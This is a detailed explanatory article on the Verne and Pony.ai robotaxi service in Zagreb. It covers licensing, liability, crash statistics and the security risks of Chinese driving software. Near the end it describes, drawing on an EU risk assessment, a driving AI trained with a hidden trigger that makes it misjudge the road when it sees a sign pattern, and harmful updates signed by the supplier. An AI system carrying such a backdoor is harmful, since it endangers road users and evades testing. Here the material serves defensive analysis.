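| Rides | Probable legal basis | Can Verne charge a fare? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rides since April, with a safety operator | Ordinary taxi law | Yes |
| Driverless test rides since September | Prototype testing rules | Probably not without the new licence |
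| Paid driverless rides, planned for 2027 | Licence for automated passenger transport | Yes, once Verne has the licence |

The April service is commercial, but that is little evidence that the authorities trust the driving system, because a taxi company may charge for a ride with a qualified person at the controls even if the software is mediocre. A licence for paid driverless rides would be much better evidence, since the authorities would have to approve the car, the operating area and the service without relying on a safety operator.

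### What Verne still needs

For paid driverless rides, the bills suggest the following order, although Verne could work on several steps at once:

1. Zagreb adopts its new traffic rules, with the interior ministry's consent.
2. Verne obtains a certificate for the Arcfox with Gen-7 as a fully automated vehicle.
3. The transport ministry's commission tests the service and writes a favourable report.
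4. The ministry issues the licence.

The first step is probably the easiest because the city has already drafted a proposal with few restrictions. The second concerns the driving system itself, so it could be the hardest. Pony.ai and Verne do not seem to have announced a certificate, and they probably did not have one in September, since they were using the prototype rules then.

A launch in 2027 is possible, but Verne's announcements are weak evidence that it will happen on time. The company doesn't control the city's vote or the ministry's test, and it has missed earlier dates even when it was doing most of the work itself.

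### EU approval and the limit of 1,500

A carmaker normally gets type approval in one EU country, and the others must then accept the vehicle. Regulation 2022/1426 extends this system to the driving systems of fully automated vehicles and sets the technical requirements and the procedure for checking them. The regulation also covers cars that a person can drive manually, so having a steering wheel does not exclude the Arcfox.

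The main restriction on this route is that only vehicles made in small series qualify. Popa put the limit at 1,500 vehicles a year and contrasted it with Pony.ai and its partners' plan to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe.

The limit is less strict than that contrast makes it sound. Under the EU's general regulation on vehicle approval, 2018/858, the limit for passenger cars applies to how many cars of each type enter the EU market or go into service in a year, not to the total number of robotaxis on the road. Pony.ai could therefore introduce 2,000 Arcfoxes over two years. It could also use a second car model, which would normally have its own limit.

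Verne's planned 30 cars are 2% of the annual limit. The limit would matter much more to a company that wanted tens of thousands of identical robotaxis, because the company could not spread development and approval costs over a large production run. On 11 September 2026, Popa described the limit as still in force.

Croatia's Road Traffic Safety Act also accepts a national certificate for an individual vehicle as a basis for registration. In theory, Verne might use such certificates for a small fleet, although it is uncertain whether the authorities would accept them for cars without a driver. Approving thousands of cars one by one would be impractical.

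National permission applies only in the country that grants it, because it rests on that country's law and one authority's judgement. If Croatia lets a prototype carry guests to Zagreb airport, Slovenia does not have to let the same car into Ljubljana. EU type approval requires other EU countries to accept the vehicle, but they can still decide where driverless cars may operate and who may carry passengers in them.

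Verne's licence would cover a particular area of Croatia, and a service in another city, such as Split, would need that city's approval. Verne would also have to be based in Croatia and keep its operators there. A company expanding across Europe could therefore use the same type approval in every country but would need new local permits almost everywhere.

### A driverless car runs a red light

Suppose Verne has its licence and a driverless Arcfox is carrying a paying passenger through Zagreb. The car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg.

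Verne would normally pay any traffic fine because it owns the car. The passenger has done nothing wrong, and the remote operator was not driving. The fine is €230 more than a human driver would pay.

Verne can avoid the fine if hackers or other unauthorised people caused the offence, or if another person or company was at fault. The government gave the example of a defect in the driving system that the software manufacturer was responsible for fixing. If Gen-7 had misclassified the red light as green, Pony.ai might have to pay. A remote operator who had wrongly told a stationary car to proceed could also be liable.

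Verne would have to give the authorities credible information about who was responsible and what they did. That could be awkward because much of the evidence against Pony.ai would probably come from Pony.ai's own system.

The interior ministry could demand the driving data from Verne or the manufacturer, including telemetry and anything recorded through the car's communications equipment. The collision would trigger the 30-day rule. It would probably also activate the event data recorder, in which case Verne would have to keep the video for 90 days. Losing the video would cost €132,000, about 250 times the fine in this example, so Verne would have little reason to destroy it.

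If the car ran the light without hitting anyone, there might be much less evidence. The event data recorder might not activate, and the system would then save no video. Verne would have to keep the driving data only if the incident counted as a danger to traffic. Running the light should count, but Verne would be the first to decide whether it did. The police might have to rely on a traffic camera or a witness.

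The cyclist would claim for the injuries from the insurer of Verne's car. When members of parliament asked about compensation, the government said that recent amendments to the law on compulsory motor insurance already covered damage caused by fully automated vehicles. The Croatian parliament (Hrvatski sabor) had passed these amendments, the *Zakon o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o obveznim osiguranjima u prometu* (2023), in December 2023. Many of the changes were needed to bring an EU directive on motor insurance into Croatian law, according to Marin's *Amendments in the Legislative Framework for Motor Liability Insurance* (2024).

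The insurance bill of November 2023 defined an "automated vehicle" by referring to the Road Traffic Safety Act, where the term then meant a car without a driver (Hrvatski sabor, 2023). A year later, the traffic amendments changed the meaning to a car whose driver may still have to step in, and created "fully automated vehicle" as a separate term. If nobody has updated the insurance law, its rules on automated vehicles could literally apply to cars that may still need a driver instead of driverless ones.

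Despite this gap, a court would probably still award the cyclist compensation, because the government's intention was clear and a driverless Arcfox is still a motor vehicle that needs insurance. The gap is more likely to cause a dispute between companies over who ultimately pays.

The insurer or Verne could try to recover money from Pony.ai if the driving system was defective. Their chances would depend partly on the contract between Verne and Pony.ai, which is secret. The new EU product liability directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, but it applies only to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, so it probably would not cover the cars already in Zagreb.

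**Criminal liability.** If the cyclist had died, prosecutors would also have had to consider criminal charges. Sabina Glasovac, speaking for the Social Democrats, asked in parliament how criminal liability would work for these cars. The government answered that only companies can own them and that Croatia already has a law on the criminal liability of companies. That law generally requires a responsible person in the company to be at fault. It could apply if a manager had ignored warnings about the software, but perhaps not if everyone had done their job properly and the car still caused a death.

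If the same thing happened in today's paid service, the police would probably treat the safety operator as the driver and fine them, even though the computer ran the light. This assumes that ordinary taxi law applies.

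## The service so far and what it shows about safety

By mid-October 2026, Verne's paid service had completed more than 5,000 rides, according to Mrazović. Every ride had a safety operator in the car. One of the robotaxis was in a collision in November, and in early December the public still could not take a driverless ride. Verne has shown that it can run a small taxi service with self-driving cars. But the cars have driven much too little to show whether, without operators, they would be as safe as human drivers.

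| Start | Who can ride | Area | Fare | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Users of Verne's app, at first from a waiting list | About 90 square kilometres, more than 100 by September | €1.99 at launch | Yes |
| 19 August | Uber customers as well | Key parts of the city, including the centre | Shown in Uber's app | Yes |
| 10 September | Invited passengers | A 22-kilometre airport route | Not a commercial service | No |

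### The paid service

Pony.ai announced on 8 April that "members of the public" could book rides, but in early May about 300 people were using the service and around 4,000 were on the waiting list, according to AFP's report in The Star. The active users had joined the list early, Simmonds reported, so they were probably keener on the technology than the average taxi passenger.

Verne started with nine cars, according to Alvarez, and had ten by May. They ran from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., and people in Zagreb rarely saw one. Pejković told AFP that the low fare was meant to attract users and encourage feedback, and that prices would probably rise as the service grew.

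On 19 August the cars also became available through Uber. Uber customers cannot specifically order a robotaxi (Matanović, 2026, *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*). The app shows the price as it does for any other Uber ride, and it is unclear whether Uber customers also pay €1.99. The companies did not say how large the fleet was at the time, according to The Next Web.

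The 5,000 rides work out at about 27 a day between April and mid-October. If Verne had ten cars throughout, each averaged fewer than three paid trips a day. The companies reported "thousands" of rides in August and "several thousand" in September, which is too vague to show whether Uber brought in many more passengers.

### Driverless rides to the airport

The driverless test rides run between Verne's headquarters in Buzin, in the south of Zagreb, and the airport. The companies give the route's length as 22 kilometres, but this probably covers both directions. A journalist's ride from the headquarters to the airport took about 17 minutes, according to Novi list's *Vozili smo se zagrebačkim robotaksijem* (2026). Covering 22 kilometres in that time would require an average of 78 km/h, on a route with junctions and traffic lights and in a car whose top speed in the tests is 80 km/h. Covering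 11 kilometres would require a much more plausible 39 km/h.

The speed limit also affects the route. Vitas reported in *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača* that the car avoids the city bypass and takes the road towards Velika Gorica, the town next to the airport. The tests therefore cover more than motorway driving, where the car would mostly have to stay in its lane. Mrazović's car dealt with traffic lights, junctions and pedestrian crossings.

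News reports differed on how passengers get these rides. Popa wrote that passengers book through Uber, Alvarez described the passengers as invited, and Matanović reported that nobody could order a driverless ride in either app.

The companies' own announcement supports Alvarez and Matanović. The English version, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, mentions only "invited passengers". The Croatian text, as reported in Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu*, states that the rides are not yet commercial and will not be available in Verne's or Uber's app at this stage. A sentence in the English version about Uber offering access to "the service" may have misled Popa, but it refers to the paid rides with safety operators.

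### What riders reported

In May, Verne said that about 90% of early passengers had given the paid service four or five stars, and by September the average rating was 4.7 out of 5. These are Verne's own figures, and the low fare of €1.99 may have raised the ratings. Ratings are also a poor measure of safety, because a passenger looking at the screen may not notice that the car has misjudged a cyclist.

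The journalists who tried the driverless car in October were impressed too. Vitas, who rode in the rain, called the car's behaviour flawless, and Mrazović said the same of his ride, which had no sudden braking. The Novi list reporter's fear faded within minutes, and the reporter wrote that even a stubborn sceptic would be won over. Some drivers honked because the robotaxi kept to the traffic rules, but more stared at the empty driver's seat and then smiled.

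The honking matters a little for safety. Drivers behind a robotaxi who expect it to exceed the speed limit may follow too closely or overtake impatiently, and the robotaxi can then be in a crash that its software did not directly cause.

A few good rides are very weak evidence of safety. Even a car that made an obvious mistake once every ten hours, which would be terrible for a taxi, would have about a 97% chance of completing a 17-minute ride without one and about a 92% chance of completing three. The journalists could also have missed help from a remote operator, since the car can ask for advice without the passengers knowing.

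Pejković told Vitas that adapting Pony.ai's technology from Chinese traffic to Croatian conditions had taken time but was finished. The test rides are not enough to confirm this. The driverless cars had been using one route for about a month, and Verne still had to extend the tests to the rest of the city.

### The 2026 target

In May, Verne aimed to switch to driverless operation by the end of 2026 if the authorities approved. In August, the partners mentioned driverless rides "as a goal, not as a deadline", in Matanović's words. By October, Verne was telling journalists that the public would have to wait until 2027 for driverless rides.

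In early December, every paying customer still had a safety operator. Unless that changes in the last weeks of the year, Verne will have missed its target. It could argue that the September tests were the start of the switch it had promised, but in May it spoke of the service itself becoming driverless.

Zagreb had not yet adopted the traffic rules that a paid driverless service needs, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the cars drive badly. Uber also requires robotaxis to pass its own safety checks before it offers them. The unpaid tests are better evidence of how ready the technology is, because they can go ahead without permission to charge passengers. In September, the companies promised to extend these tests over the following months. If the tests are still mostly on the airport route next spring, it will be harder to blame the delay on the city.

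### Distance and collisions

Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told AFP in May that there had been no reported collisions over "tens of thousands" of kilometres. The September announcement gave a total of more than 200,000 kilometres since the April launch but did not repeat the claim about collisions, so any claim that the cars drove the full distance without a crash is an assumption.

It is also unclear how much of the distance the computer drove. Alvarez called the kilometres "autonomous", but the companies wrote only that the fleet had logged them "in operations", which could include stretches that a safety operator drove by hand.

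Most of the driving was probably not for customers. Even if the service had completed 5,000 rides by September, 200,000 kilometres would be 40 kilometres per ride, nearly four times the distance from Buzin to the airport. The cars must have spent much of their time driving to pick-up points, testing new zones or collecting data. Kilometres without customers are just as useful for judging the software, as long as the software was driving.

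*FOTO Rimčev robotaksi sudjelovao u prometnoj nesreći, imamo reakciju iz Vernea* (Butinović and Matanović, 2026) reported on 22 November that a Verne robotaxi had been in a collision at a junction, apparently where Avenija Marina Držića meets Ulica kneza Branimira. The people involved had moved the vehicles off the road, and the police and Verne were gathering information about the cause. The crash was probably minor, because people normally leave the vehicles in place after a serious one so that the police can examine the scene.

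That junction is near the city centre, well away from the airport route, so there was probably a safety operator in the car. Whether the collision counts against Gen-7 depends on who caused it and whether the computer was driving. A robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light, but the collision would be much more worrying if Gen-7 pulled out in front of another car and the safety operator failed to stop it.

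### How much 200,000 kilometres can prove

Suppose the cars had driven all 200,000 kilometres without a crash. A fairly dangerous system could also do this by luck. If a system has *r* crashes per kilometre on average, and the crashes are independent of one another, its chance of driving *N* kilometres without one is:

*P*(no crash) = e^(−*rN*)

To find the highest crash rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a crash-free run would have only a 5% chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *rN* = 2.996, or approximately:

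*r* = 3 / *N*

For 200,000 kilometres, the limit is one crash per 67,000 kilometres. A crash-free record of that length would be good evidence that the cars crash less often than the limit, but it could not rule out a rate of one crash per 100,000 kilometres. The "tens of thousands" of kilometres Cindrić cited in May were even weaker evidence. If that meant 40,000, the limit was one crash per 13,000 kilometres.

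Human drivers crash far less often than either limit. Police in the United States record about six million crashes a year over roughly five trillion kilometres of driving, or one per 850,000 kilometres. At that rate, ordinary drivers would have a 79% chance of covering 200,000 kilometres without a recorded crash. Drivers who crashed ten times as often would still have nearly a 10% chance.

The table lists how far the Zagreb cars would have to drive without a crash to show, with the same 95% confidence, that they match American drivers. The last column assumes that the fleet keeps driving about 1,300 kilometres a day, its average from April to September.

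| Type of crash | Approximate human rate | Crash-free distance needed | Time at the Zagreb pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by police | One per 850,000 km | 2.6 million km | 5.4 years |
| Causing an injury | One per 3 million km | 9 million km | 19 years |
| Fatal | One per 130 million km | 390 million km | About 830 years |

If the fleet grew to 30 cars, each driving as much as one of today's ten, the first comparison would take a little under two years. No realistic fleet in Zagreb could provide enough evidence about deaths, so that evidence has to come from much larger services elsewhere.

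The American figures are only a rough guide for Zagreb. They include long motorway trips, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than city driving, so a fair standard for a city taxi would allow somewhat more crashes per kilometre. They also leave out many small collisions that drivers never report. If Verne counted every minor collision, its cars would look worse than human drivers even if they were equally safe.

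The November collision barely changes the limit on the crash rate, because the fleet had also driven farther by then, about 300,000 kilometres if it kept up its earlier pace. With one crash instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, which gives a limit of one crash per 63,000 kilometres. Average American drivers would have about a 30% chance of at least one police-recorded crash over 300,000 kilometres, so a single collision is not evidence that the robotaxis are dangerous.

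These estimates treat all kilometres as equal, but Verne keeps adding zones and Pony.ai can update the software. An uneventful month in Novi Zagreb with last spring's software is weak evidence of how the current version handles a tram stop in the centre.

### What the safety operator hides

Kilometres driven with a safety operator on board test Gen-7 and the operator together. Suppose Gen-7 on its own would cause a crash every 100,000 kilometres, and the operator prevented nine out of ten. The fleet would then have one crash per million kilometres, slightly better than the American average for human drivers. Without the operators, Verne's fleet would crash more than eight times as often as that average.

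The operator could also make the record look worse, for example by braking unnecessarily and causing the car behind to hit the robotaxi. But a trained person whose main task is to watch for danger will probably prevent more crashes than they cause.

Pony.ai's history illustrates how a safety driver can keep software faults out of crash reports. The fault that led to the company's 2022 recall in the United States had already caused a crash. In October 2021 the driving system shut down in a test car in Fremont, California, and the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was in the car to take over. An attentive safety driver might have prevented the crash, and there would have been nothing to report.

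It would therefore be most useful to know how often safety operators in Zagreb take over, and why. Cindrić said only that most rides went "without any intervention", which could describe very different rates. If the average ride is 10 kilometres and 90% of rides need no intervention, an operator steps in about once every 100 kilometres. If 99.9% need none, it is about once every 10,000 kilometres. The first system would be far from ready to drive without an operator, while the second might be ready, depending on what the operators had prevented.

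A takeover doesn't always mean the car was about to crash. An operator may step in because the car is blocking a tram or because a passenger feels unwell. To find out which cases were dangerous, engineers can replay them in simulation and check what the car would have done without help, as Pony.ai presumably does.

The companies do not appear to have published any of the following for Zagreb:

- the number of takeovers, and how many of them prevented a crash
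- how often driverless cars ask a remote operator for help
- the distance that the cars have covered without a safety operator
- a complete list of collisions, including those that other drivers caused

They could publish such figures. California requires companies that test self-driving cars with safety drivers to report their takeovers, and Pony.ai did so when it tested there. A company can easily make its takeover count look better, though, because it has some freedom to decide which ones to include. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crashes in American cities alongside an estimate for human drivers on similar roads, which is more informative than a total distance and a star rating.

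The driverless rides avoid the problem of the operator, but there are very few of them. If the cars made 20 one-way airport trips a day from 10 September to 3 December, they would have driven about 18,500 kilometres. If none of those trips ended in a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate would be one per 6,200 kilometres, a distance many people drive in half a year. The real number of trips may well have been lower, because these were tests for invited passengers.

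### Pony.ai's record in China

Pony.ai reports 40 million driverless kilometres worldwide, most of them in China. That is about 200 times the distance driven in Zagreb, and there was no safety operator to catch mistakes. At the American rate, human drivers would have had about 47 police-recorded crashes over that distance. A count of that size would be enough to estimate the crash rate to within roughly 30%.

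Pony.ai's September announcement gives the distance driven but not the number of crashes, so it proves little about safety. The distance is good evidence that cities have let the company keep operating, which they might not have done after a series of serious accidents. But outsiders cannot check how many smaller accidents there were.

In May 2025 a Pony.ai robotaxi caught fire on a road in Beijing. The company said that no passengers were inside and that nobody was hurt. The car was probably an older model, because Pony.ai had presented Gen-7 only the month before. A fire is usually a problem with the vehicle rather than with how the software drives, so it would not affect the crash rate. Fires still matter for a driverless service, because passengers would have to notice the danger and get out without a driver's help.

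Pony.ai's record in China would be a better starting point than the Zagreb figures alone, though even an excellent record there might not apply to Zagreb. If Pony.ai published its Chinese crashes by severity and its takeovers in both countries, outsiders could check whether safety operators have to take over Gen-7 cars more often in Croatia than they did in Guangzhou before the cars there began running without them.

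For now, the best outside evidence on safety is probably the low premium insurers charge for Pony.ai's cars in China. Verne has not said what it pays to insure a robotaxi in Zagreb.

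## Chinese driving technology on European roads

The cars in Zagreb raise a security question as well as a road-safety one, because both the vehicle and its driving software come from China. In January 2026, cybersecurity experts from the EU's member states warned that a hostile government could force a supplier to tamper with such cars. There appears to be no public evidence that this has happened in Zagreb, and no EU law stops Verne from using Pony.ai's system.

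### What is Chinese and what is not

Pony.ai agreed with BAIC's electric-car arm in November 2024 to develop Level 4 vehicles together, according to Driving Vision News (2025). The main computer uses chips from Nvidia, an American company. Pony.ai started in California, but most of its robotaxis and much of its engineering are now in China.

Verne's side of the business, including the fleet, the permits and its own app, is Croatian, and Uber's app is American.

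Newmobility.news called the service "a Chinese spin-off". That is unfair to Verne, which does a lot of the work, but it is close to the truth on security, because Pony.ai's software controls what a car does at a junction, even though Verne can decide where the car goes and whether it leaves the depot.

### Why Chinese companies come to Europe

Pony.ai has experience running driverless services in China, and its hardware is becoming cheap. European taxi fares are several times higher than Chinese ones, so the same car could earn far more in Europe if enough people used it.

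The United States also has high fares, but it is closing its market to Chinese driving technology. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against selling cars with automated driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The rule applies to software from model year 2027, with similar limits on communications hardware from model year 2030. Pony.ai's Nasdaq listing does not exempt it, because the rule depends on who controls the supplier and which country has jurisdiction over it. Yu (2026) reported in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* that proposed legislation would add limits on Chinese ownership that could affect even carmakers based outside China.

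S&P Global reports that Chinese developers have responded by opening European headquarters, securing data agreements and testing on European roads, and that local companies worry about the competition. Uber, an American company, is offering Europeans a technology that its own government is shutting out of new American cars.

### What the cars could reveal

A robotaxi's cameras capture faces, number plates and buildings, and its lidar measures the shape of its surroundings. A private car may collect some of the same data, but it is parked for most of the day, while Verne's cars are on the road for up to 14 hours. Verne's cars also carry a detailed map of the city, and the booking apps record who travelled where.

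The experts' warning appeared in *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by the NIS Cooperation Group, through which EU countries coordinate on cybersecurity. The assessment describes how someone with such data could follow individuals, even if the data had been anonymised, or work out who visits a military site and when. The military risk is plausible in Zagreb because the operating area includes the airport, which shares its site with the air force base where Croatia keeps its Rafale fighters.

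The cars probably cannot send all their camera footage over a mobile network. If each of the 14 cameras produced a compressed video stream of 10 megabits a second, one car would collect about 880 gigabytes in a 14-hour day. A steady mobile connection of 50 megabits a second could carry only a little over a third of that. The rest would have to leave the car at the depot, where Verne could in principle control the transfer. But a spy would not need all the footage, and on the same assumptions a one-minute clip from one camera would take 12 seconds to send.

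It therefore matters where the data go. In 2024 Pony.ai signed an agreement with Luxembourg and said it intended to build its European data centre there, according to *Pony.ai to advance autonomous mobility from Luxembourg*, published by the Consulate General of Luxembourg in San Francisco. Pony.ai made this plan well before the Zagreb service, and it is unclear whether the centre is operating or handles data from Croatia. Pony.ai has also worked with the cloud division of the Chinese internet company Tencent since April 2025, but this does not show that Tencent stores data from Zagreb.

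The companies' announcements about Zagreb have concentrated on the cars and the division of work. Four questions about the data remain:

- Which recordings leave the car, and how long does each company keep them?
- In which country are the servers?
- Can Pony.ai's engineers in China open the recordings or use them to train software?
- Who owns the map of Zagreb?

Verne's privacy notice should show who receives customers' personal data and whether the data leaves the EU, because EU data protection law (the GDPR) requires companies to disclose both. The law does not require the notice to cover non-personal data, such as a map of tram tracks.

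The Chinese carmaker BYD has been more specific about its own cars, telling Reuters that nobody in China can remotely access the data they process or store, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). Such an assurance is useful mainly if an outside auditor can check it.

### Who could change or stop a car

Software updates are the more serious problem. A modern car normally checks an update's digital signature before installing it, to make sure that it comes from the manufacturer. This blocks updates from hackers who don't have the signing key, but not a harmful update that the manufacturer signs on a government's orders.

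The NIS Cooperation Group put this among the 14 most serious of the 107 risks it identified. In its scenario, a "hostile third country" makes a carmaker or parts supplier hide malicious software or hardware in its products. An ordinary update could then deliver the malicious software to a whole fleet without anyone noticing at first.

Manufacturers already have some of the necessary access. In 2022, a tractor maker remotely disabled machines stolen in the war in Ukraine. In 2025, the Oslo transport company Ruter tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that Yutong could, in theory, stop it remotely. The assessment calls this an "undisclosed functionality". Neither case was an attack by the manufacturer, but both show that a company can keep considerable control over a vehicle after selling it.

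The limits on Pony.ai's remote operators do not prevent an update from changing the driving software itself. Verne has not said whether it can inspect or refuse an update from Pony.ai.

The assessment also considers tampering during training. A driving system could learn to behave normally except when it detects a particular signal, such as an unusual pattern on a sign, and then misjudge the road. Ordinary test drives would be unlikely to reveal this, because testers would have to show the car the right signal by chance. The experts knew of no recorded attack aimed directly at a car's onboard AI, but noted that one would be hard to prove.

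Experts from the member states rated the likelihood of these risks as "medium" and the impact as "critical", the highest combination any of the 107 received. The text describes the deliberate use of cars as weapons as "not highly likely". The ratings are judgements because there are no past attacks from which to calculate a probability.

The safety operators in the paid service offer some protection against sabotage as well as bugs. If a malicious update made the car accelerate towards a crossing, the operator could try to brake. Removing the operators therefore makes the security of updates more important.

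### What Chinese law can require

China's national intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. François Kalfon, a French member of the European Parliament, cited the law in November 2026 when he argued that connected cars from outside the EU should not have access to sensitive sites.

It is less certain how the law would apply to data held by a European subsidiary, and the law's existence does not prove that the Chinese state has asked Pony.ai for anything. But the Chinese authorities might not need a clear legal claim to the data. Pony.ai needs their permission to operate in its largest market, so it would find a request very difficult to refuse, whatever its contract with Verne says.

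China treats foreign cars as a security risk too. Tesla's Shanghai-built cars had to pass data-security tests before the authorities certified them in 2024, according to *Smartphones on wheels*, a report by the Polish research institute OSW. OSW considers China's current approach defensive but thinks China could later use connected cars offensively. China's precautions are a good reason to take the risk seriously, because Beijing evidently thinks a car's data can be valuable to a foreign government.

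### The EU's rules in December 2026

The EU has no equivalent of the American ban. Its existing laws cover parts of the problem, and the measure aimed most directly at Chinese suppliers is still under negotiation.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a service like Verne's |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force; EU governments agreed a position on simplifying it in October | Protects faces, number plates and trip records, but not purely technical data |
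| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force through type approval | Require carmakers to manage cybersecurity and software updates |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Became law in 2024 | Excludes cars that Regulation 155 covers, but includes some separately sold components |
| Risk assessment and supply-chain toolbox | Published in February; not binding | Recommend reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers |
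| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Proposed in January; not yet law | Could restrict individual suppliers in critical sectors |
| Extra duties on Chinese electric cars | In place since October 2024, normally for five years | Make imported cars more expensive |

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries without comparable protection. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, traffic flows and aggregated technical data can fall outside the GDPR, and the EU has no comprehensive rules for sending such data abroad. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes changes that EU governments want to make. These are meant to simplify data protection and the reporting of cyber incidents, and are not a response to Chinese cars.

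The vehicle rules have a different weakness. They were designed mainly to ensure traffic safety and stop outside attackers, so a supplier with legitimate access can get around many of the controls. It is also uncertain how far the rules apply to the Zagreb cars, because the companies have not said what approval the cars have.

The revised Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, goes further. Charalambous and Michael explain in *The spotlight on suppliers* (2026) that it follows the EU's 2020 recommendations on 5G mobile networks. The Commission's draft would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Suppliers with ties to those countries could then have lost access to essential infrastructure. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times put the number of critical sectors at 18, including transport, in *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial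 bills violate WTO rules* (2026).

At the end of November, EU governments reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries as cybersecurity risks. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026), citing Politico, says they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also reported the change and noted that Chinese suppliers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. The EU would have to make its case against each company separately.

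Pony.ai would then no longer be at risk merely for being Chinese, but the EU could still act against the company itself. It is unclear whether ten taxis would count as critical infrastructure, though a fleet that thousands of commuters relied on might. The European Parliament also has a say in the final law, and the Dutch member Bart Groothuis has criticised the governments' retreat.

The Commission had already published the risk assessment and proposed CSA2 when industry insiders, cited by Newmobility.news, said the EU was paying "zero attention" to the origin of robotaxi technology. Their claim was exaggerated, but neither step had yet produced a binding restriction.

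The tariffs address unfair subsidies, not security. Depending on the manufacturer, they add as much as 35.3% to the ordinary 10% duty. If a robotaxi entered the EU at Pony.ai's target price of 230,000 yuan, or about €29,000, the highest rate would bring the total duty to roughly €13,000. Over six years that is about €6 a day, equal to the fares from three rides at Verne's launch price. This would be a significant cost, but much less than paying a safety operator.

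### What single countries have done

On 4 November 2026, Kalfon and 13 other members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to have the EU's cybersecurity agency assess BYD. They also asked whether the Commission would restrict Chinese vehicles' access to strategic sites and exclude BYD from public contracts. The Commission usually has six weeks to reply, so its answer was not due until mid-December.

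Kalfon said that Poland, Britain and Israel had taken measures, but did not specify them. He also said Norwegian soldiers had discovered during an exercise that rented Chinese vehicles had filmed them and the access codes to their bases. He did not name the brand or say whether the recordings left the vehicles. A month earlier, the US military had banned BYD cars from its Kadena base in Japan without giving details.

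Banning Chinese cars from a barracks is a much smaller step than banning them from public roads. Croatia could impose a similar restriction under its existing law by excluding the streets around a military site from the approved operating area. None of the known conditions for Croatia's driverless taxi licence concerns the nationality of the software supplier.

Public contracts may become another obstacle. In September, the Commission proposed rules for public tenders that could favour bids with more European content. Verne's service is private, so such rules would affect it only if a city wanted to buy robotaxi rides as public transport. They are also an imprecise way to improve security. BYD could still bid because it has a factory in Hungary, but building a car there does not change who writes its software.

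### Dependence or access

Six years after the recommendations on 5G mobile networks, Europe is still trying to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from critical systems. Removing a robotaxi supplier could be harder in one respect, because a car designed around one company's sensors and computers may be useless without that company's software. A city with 2,000 such cars might have to choose between keeping a supplier it no longer trusted and losing part of its transport.

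There is also an industrial risk, because driving systems improve with data and the developers with the first large fleets collect the most. If Chinese companies win that early business because they are cheaper, European ones may never catch up. China's tests for Tesla strengthen the case for conditions, since Pony.ai would have little reason to object if Europe applied similar requirements.

Without Pony.ai, Zagreb would probably not have a robotaxi service, and Europe has few self-driving technology suppliers of its own. Excluding the Chinese companies could leave cities dependent on American ones, with less competition and higher prices. American companies are also subject to government pressure, and any manufacturer that can update a car remotely can misuse that ability.

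China's trade-promotion council makes a related argument. Its spokesperson, Yang Fan, said the EU's proposals went beyond what security required and broke trade rules (刘, 2026, *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*). Yang wants the EU to be neutral about technology and judge it by performance. The council represents Chinese business interests, but testing each product is sensible where tests work. Tests are much less reliable for finding a hidden function that somebody might activate in five years than for measuring braking distances.

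Pony.ai also has a strong commercial reason not to abuse its technology, because one proven case of sabotage would end its business abroad. This makes voluntary abuse very unlikely, but it offers less protection against coercion, because a government in a serious conflict with Europe might not care about Pony.ai's exports.

Local control would also limit the damage after a first attack. Verne can keep its cars in the depot, and the interior ministry can ground driverless ones after a serious incident. But neither power would help detect a hidden function before it was used.

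The case for banning the present service is weak, because ten taxis would be of little use as a weapon and their cameras would add little to the phones and dashboard cameras already on Zagreb's streets. There is a much stronger case for setting conditions before the fleet grows. Pony.ai wants European customers and approvals now, so cities and operators can demand more from it than they could once they depended on its cars.

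### Which safeguards would help

| Concern | Possible safeguard | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings reach China | Servers in the EU, with encryption keys and access logs under European control | Someone with authorised access could still copy data |
| Cars film sensitive sites | No-go zones and automatic deletion of images | Cameras can see beyond the edge of a zone |
| A harmful update | Installation only with Verne's approval, after independent tests and a trial on one car | A function designed to stay hidden during tests |
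| Pony.ai stops the cars | A second supplier, and a contractual right to keep using the software | The second supplier's cars may be too few to replace the fleet |

The NIS Cooperation Group recommends some of this, including guidelines for keeping sensitive non-personal data in Europe and using more than one supplier. It also wants its findings to influence EU funding. A future project like Verne's might therefore have to explain its choice of software supplier before receiving public money.

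Storing data in the EU is an easy safeguard to announce, but it offers little protection if an engineer in Guangzhou can log into the server. A complete ban on access could make the cars less safe, because engineers need some recordings to correct mistakes. It would be better to let Pony.ai see selected recordings, with faces and number plates blurred, and have Verne or an auditor log each transfer.

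Software updates should require signatures from both Pony.ai and Verne, so that neither could install one alone. This would stop Pony.ai from changing the whole fleet overnight, but it would also slow down urgent repairs. Verne would need engineers who could assess the updates, because its signature would add little without them.

No safeguard in the table deals fully with a function hidden during training. Inspectors can read ordinary code line by line, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers or more, and nobody can reliably find a hidden trigger by looking at them. A separate emergency-braking system from another supplier could reduce the danger if Gen-7 could not switch it off, but that system would still have to avoid braking for harmless things such as shadows.

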